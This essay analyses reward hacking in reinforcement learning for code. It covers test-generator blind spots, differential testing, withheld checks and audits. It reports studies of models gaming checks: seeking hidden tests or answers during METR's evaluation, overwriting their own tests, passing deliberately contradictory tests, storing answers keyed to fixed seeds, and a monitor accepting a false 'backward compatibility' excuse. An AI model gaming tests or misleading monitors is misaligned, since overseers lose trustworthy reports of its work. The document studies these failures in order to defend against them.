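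The platform could also run 100,000 inputs instead of 100, and code with the duplicate fault would then pass less than 0.01% of the time. This works only because the generator can produce duplicates. More inputs would not catch a fault that appears only in lists of more than six intervals, because the generator never produces lists that long.

### Which blind spots matter most

Training is most likely to reinforce wrong programs that are easier to write than correct ones, or that the model already writes often. The tools differ in which of these programs they miss.

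A weak property may accept a program that does almost none of the required work, such as a merge function that always returns an empty list, and fuzzing for crashes is an even weaker check. These gaps are dangerous on hard tasks, where the policy may find a trivial program long before it finds a correct one.

Programs that fail on rare or large inputs usually handle everything else correctly, so for many users they are nearly as good as correct programs. The faults become serious when real inputs differ from the generated test inputs, as with the lists of 500 intervals.

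With differential testing, an error in the reference can do more damage than an ordinary blind spot. If a policy's program repeats the error, it agrees with the reference, while a correct program disagrees. Raters who trust the reference without checking the disagreement against the task text then approve the faulty program and reject the correct one, so training favours the error. The risk is greatest if the policy wrote the reference, because programs from one model often fail on the same inputs. An incorrect property has the same effect if it rejects correct programs and accepts some wrong ones.

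### Selection without intent

This calculation applies even if the policy has no information about the tool. The policy may accidentally write programs that don't handle duplicates, and training then reinforces those programs. A model could also reason about how someone will check its program and write code for that check. The term "reward hacking" covers many ways of earning reward without doing the task, but researchers do not all apply it to accidental faults. *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor looks for signs such as values copied from the visible tests.

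An accidental fault is no better for the user than a deliberate one, but the remedies differ. If training has only favored code whose faults one test generator misses, a better generator will expose those faults, and further training can remove them. A model that reasons about its checker may also look for gaps in the new generator, including gaps that earlier training never rewarded.

METR (2026) found evidence of such reasoning when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported considerable reasoning about the evaluation environment and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some cases, the model tried to obtain information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task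 as intended.

The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

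METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough to detect. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learnt to evade detection. Similarly, if the tools find fewer failures after training, the model may have stopped making errors or may be making ones that the tools miss.

### Evidence from automatic scoring

Several training experiments have compared how programs perform on the tests that supplied the reward and on a fuller set. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten runs without a countermeasure. In seven of them, the model's programs ended up passing the visible tests 90% to 100% of the time, but passed all the tests only 1.7% of the time. Two other runs collapsed, and the last avoided exploitation but solved almost nothing. With the countermeasure at a high setting, seven of ten runs avoided exploitation, and their programs passed all the tests 23%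 to 45% of the time. Two runs still exploited the visible tests. Runs with the same settings ended so differently that a single successful run is weak evidence that a countermeasure works.

Another experiment trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on programming exercises with a deliberate flaw that let an answer replace its own tests. The model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its answers before training, and exploited it in about 79% afterwards. The same training without the flaw left the rate near zero, so the model learned the behaviour from the reward.

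Both experiments used automatic tests with large gaps. A rater who opened a program that replaced its tests would probably notice, but a subtle fault in how a program handles duplicates is harder to spot. The results support the premise that training finds whatever behavior earns reward and makes it more common, but they don't measure how often this would happen with raters who use tools.

Work on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics processors, is closer to differential testing. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trains a model with a reward for fast programs whose outputs match a reference on several random inputs. It describes reward hacking as a major failure mode and adds a check that the submitted kernel actually runs. During *CUDA-L1* (2025) training, some wrong outputs passed because they happened to fall within the comparison's tolerance. In both cases, the reward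 for speed gave the model an extra incentive to skip work, which ratings of correctness alone would not.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined finished models on 250 kernel problems. The usual test draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 passed one problem with a program that did no calculation, because the correct function leaves numbers in that range unchanged. The researchers added versions of the inputs that were three times as large, a hundred times smaller, or negative. These affected the results on 14% of the problems, and the negative inputs exposed the most failures.

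After the repair, two language models inspected the 453 kernels that were still faster than the standard implementation. Both models flagged the same six as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed four of these as exploits. A few simple changes to the input distribution had apparently removed most of the shortcuts. But the researchers checked only the kernels that both models flagged, so they may have missed others.

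In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit tests without any further training. They altered tests to contradict the task description, for instance by changing one expected output, and told the models to follow the description. Any program that passes the altered tests therefore violates the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter and fit in one file.

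These models could see the tests and usually edit them, which a policy normally can't do with a rater's tools. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. On a set of contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loose instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop if a test was wrong. Giving it the option to hand a flawed task back to a person lowered its pass rate on contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54% to 9%.

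In the same study, language models that monitored the transcripts detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench and 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case the monitor accepted the explanation that the code kept old settings working for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using those settings. Raters who only read an answer might accept such an explanation too.

### How much wrong code gets rewarded

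These experiments use tests that researchers weakened or knew to be narrow. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for wrong programs in data that developers had already used for training, which consisted of a coding agent's past solutions, kept because they passed the tests. Rajan took 873 solutions that differed from the known correct fix and ran each one alongside that fix. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the task described.

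Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes that had been rewarded for passing the tests. Across three model reviews, the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these judgments. In a newer NVIDIA collection, the same approach found wrong fixes in 2.3% of 384 rewarded solutions, a figure Rajan considers a lower bound.

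It is unclear how much such errors harm the trained model. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on the MBPP tasks in which leaky tests changed performance on unseen problems by only 0.20 percentage points. A few wrong programs may have little effect if most rewarded programs are correct, as in the example where half of the policy's programs were correct from the start.

Crude exploitation may also gain a model little reward when the tests are varied. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a suspicious pattern, usually memorised example outputs, and 59 of these failed every hidden test. The remaining one also contained a correct algorithm. But the review looked for visible tricks, so it would not have counted a program that looked legitimate but failed on long lists.

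The selection argument is therefore best supported when the policy rarely solves the task and the tests are easy to pass without solving it. The harm may be small on tasks the policy already solves often. None of this work measures how often a rater would notice the remaining faults by reading the code.

### New inputs and better tests

Drawing new random inputs for every rating takes almost no extra work and defeats answers that depend on particular test values. One of the rewarded programs in Rajan's audit, for example, recognised the tests' fixed random seeds and returned stored answers. The platform should record each seed so that a rater can reproduce a failure. New seeds do little to expose the duplicate fault, though, because 100 new inputs from the same generator still reveal it only 1% of the time.

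Changing the generator is much more effective. If ten of the 100 lists had 500 intervals each, the chance that all ten lacked a duplicate would be less than one in a billion. A language model can easily write a second generator, but somebody has to think of testing long lists first, and the oracle has to handle them. The platform can also vary the range of values and the share of awkward cases from one rating to the next. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could anticipate their four fixed input distributions.

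One suggestion is to have a language model read each program and design inputs that challenge its assumptions. A test generator can also learn during training. *ATGen* (2025) trains one by adversarial reinforcement learning and uses its tests to reward a model that writes code. That model's reward kept rising with the trained generator, whereas its ability to pass tests stagnated with an ordinary one. The comparison is only partly informative because the researchers measured each generator's success by the rewards that generator supplied.

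Adaptive tests take more computing time and can be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write tests to reject known wrong fixes, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result also failed on the correct fix. If a trusted solution exists, running each new test on it can filter out these faulty tests.

Better tests seem to produce better models. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) raised the precision and recall of tests, two measures of their accuracy, by about 11 percentage points each. Models trained with high-quality tests also performed better after reinforcement learning. Good tests are therefore worth using in training, even though they may have blind spots.

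Combining tools helps if they miss different errors. Two tools that each miss 20% of faulty programs would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. But a property-based test and a reference comparison that use the same generator will both miss a fault that appears only on inputs the generator never produces. Each extra tool also adds false alarms. If two tools each flag 5% of correct programs independently, together they flag nearly 10%, and raters have to inspect those false alarms.

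### Why a withheld check loses its value

Developers can keep one generator or property out of the rating process and use it only to test the trained policy. Because nobody rewarded the policy for passing this check, passing it is better evidence of correctness than passing the tests used for rating again.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains the difference with an example about aligned AI systems, meaning systems with the goals that their developers intended. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned system, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train a system with a random method, test it, and start again with another method whenever it fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing system is aligned:

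0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the developers penalise failures of the test during training. If a slight change would make a misaligned system pass, training will probably produce that change and leave the misalignment in place. Only about 10% of passing systems would then be aligned, the same as with no test. The 50% figure depends on passing systems being a random sample, which is no longer true once developers train against the test.

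The same thing can happen with a withheld property for merge programs. Before training, a program that passes it may usually be correct. Once ratings depend on it, the policy can learn to satisfy the property without fixing the rest of the program. This is more likely when the property is easy to satisfy. For example, if the property is only that the output has the right format, passing it soon stops being evidence that the rest of the program is correct. Matching a correct reference on varied inputs is hard without solving the task, so that check is valuable in training.

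A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes a similar distinction and argues that some imperfect measures are more useful in training and others as checks withheld from training. A commenter on the first post objected that training methods may succeed or fail together. Similarly, policies trained with the same rating tools may all learn the same fault. If a withheld check then caught that fault, developers who discarded every failing policy would have nothing to release.

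A withheld check also influences development if developers use it to choose between versions. If they test 20 versions of a policy on 400 withheld tasks, and each version writes correct programs 80% of the time, chance alone moves each score by about 2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will then be nearly 84% on average. That score overstates the chosen version's ability, even though no version trained on these tasks.

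Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study this problem when analysts test the same data repeatedly and choose each new test based on earlier results. Their remedy is to limit what the analyst learns. If a result on the withheld data is close to the result on the training data, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the analyst receives the withheld-data result with random noise added. *The Ladder* (2015) suggests why repeated use sometimes causes little harm in practice: people who check only whether a new version is clearly better than the previous best learn little about the withheld data.

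The methods of Dwork and colleagues prevent developers from overfitting to a particular sample. With a generator, the platform can do this more easily by drawing a new sample each time. But neither approach can make up for inputs that the generator never produces.

Withholding a check also has a drawback, because during training raters keep approving code with errors that only that check would catch. If developers find such an error and add the check to the rating tools, the next policy may improve, but they need a different check to measure whether it did.

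### Audits without a time limit

An expert with unlimited time can look for errors that no prepared tool covers. To estimate how often raters wrongly approve programs, the developers should have experts audit a random sample of the programs that passed the tools and that raters approved. If 2.3% of these programs are incorrect, the rate in the NVIDIA collection, experts need to audit about 129 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one incorrect program. At an hour each, that takes 129 hours, and a precise estimate takes many more.

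Auditing the tests instead of the programs also takes a lot of time. Rajan describes how the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. A language model searching for wrong solutions that pass the tests still found one for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired collection.

Automatic comparison can reduce the experts' work where a trusted solution exists. Checking the 873 training solutions cost $45.88, or about 5 cents each, and left 169 differences on inputs the tasks described. Experts could review these first, but they would also need to examine some randomly chosen programs without a reported difference, because otherwise the audit would miss the same errors as the comparison.

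Experts can then turn the errors they find into new tests. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's data, Rajan's system produced a test that the correct fix passed and the wrong one failed. Adding such tests to the rating tools stops code with those errors from being approved, but the next audit has to use newly written programs, because by then the policy will have trained against the new tests.
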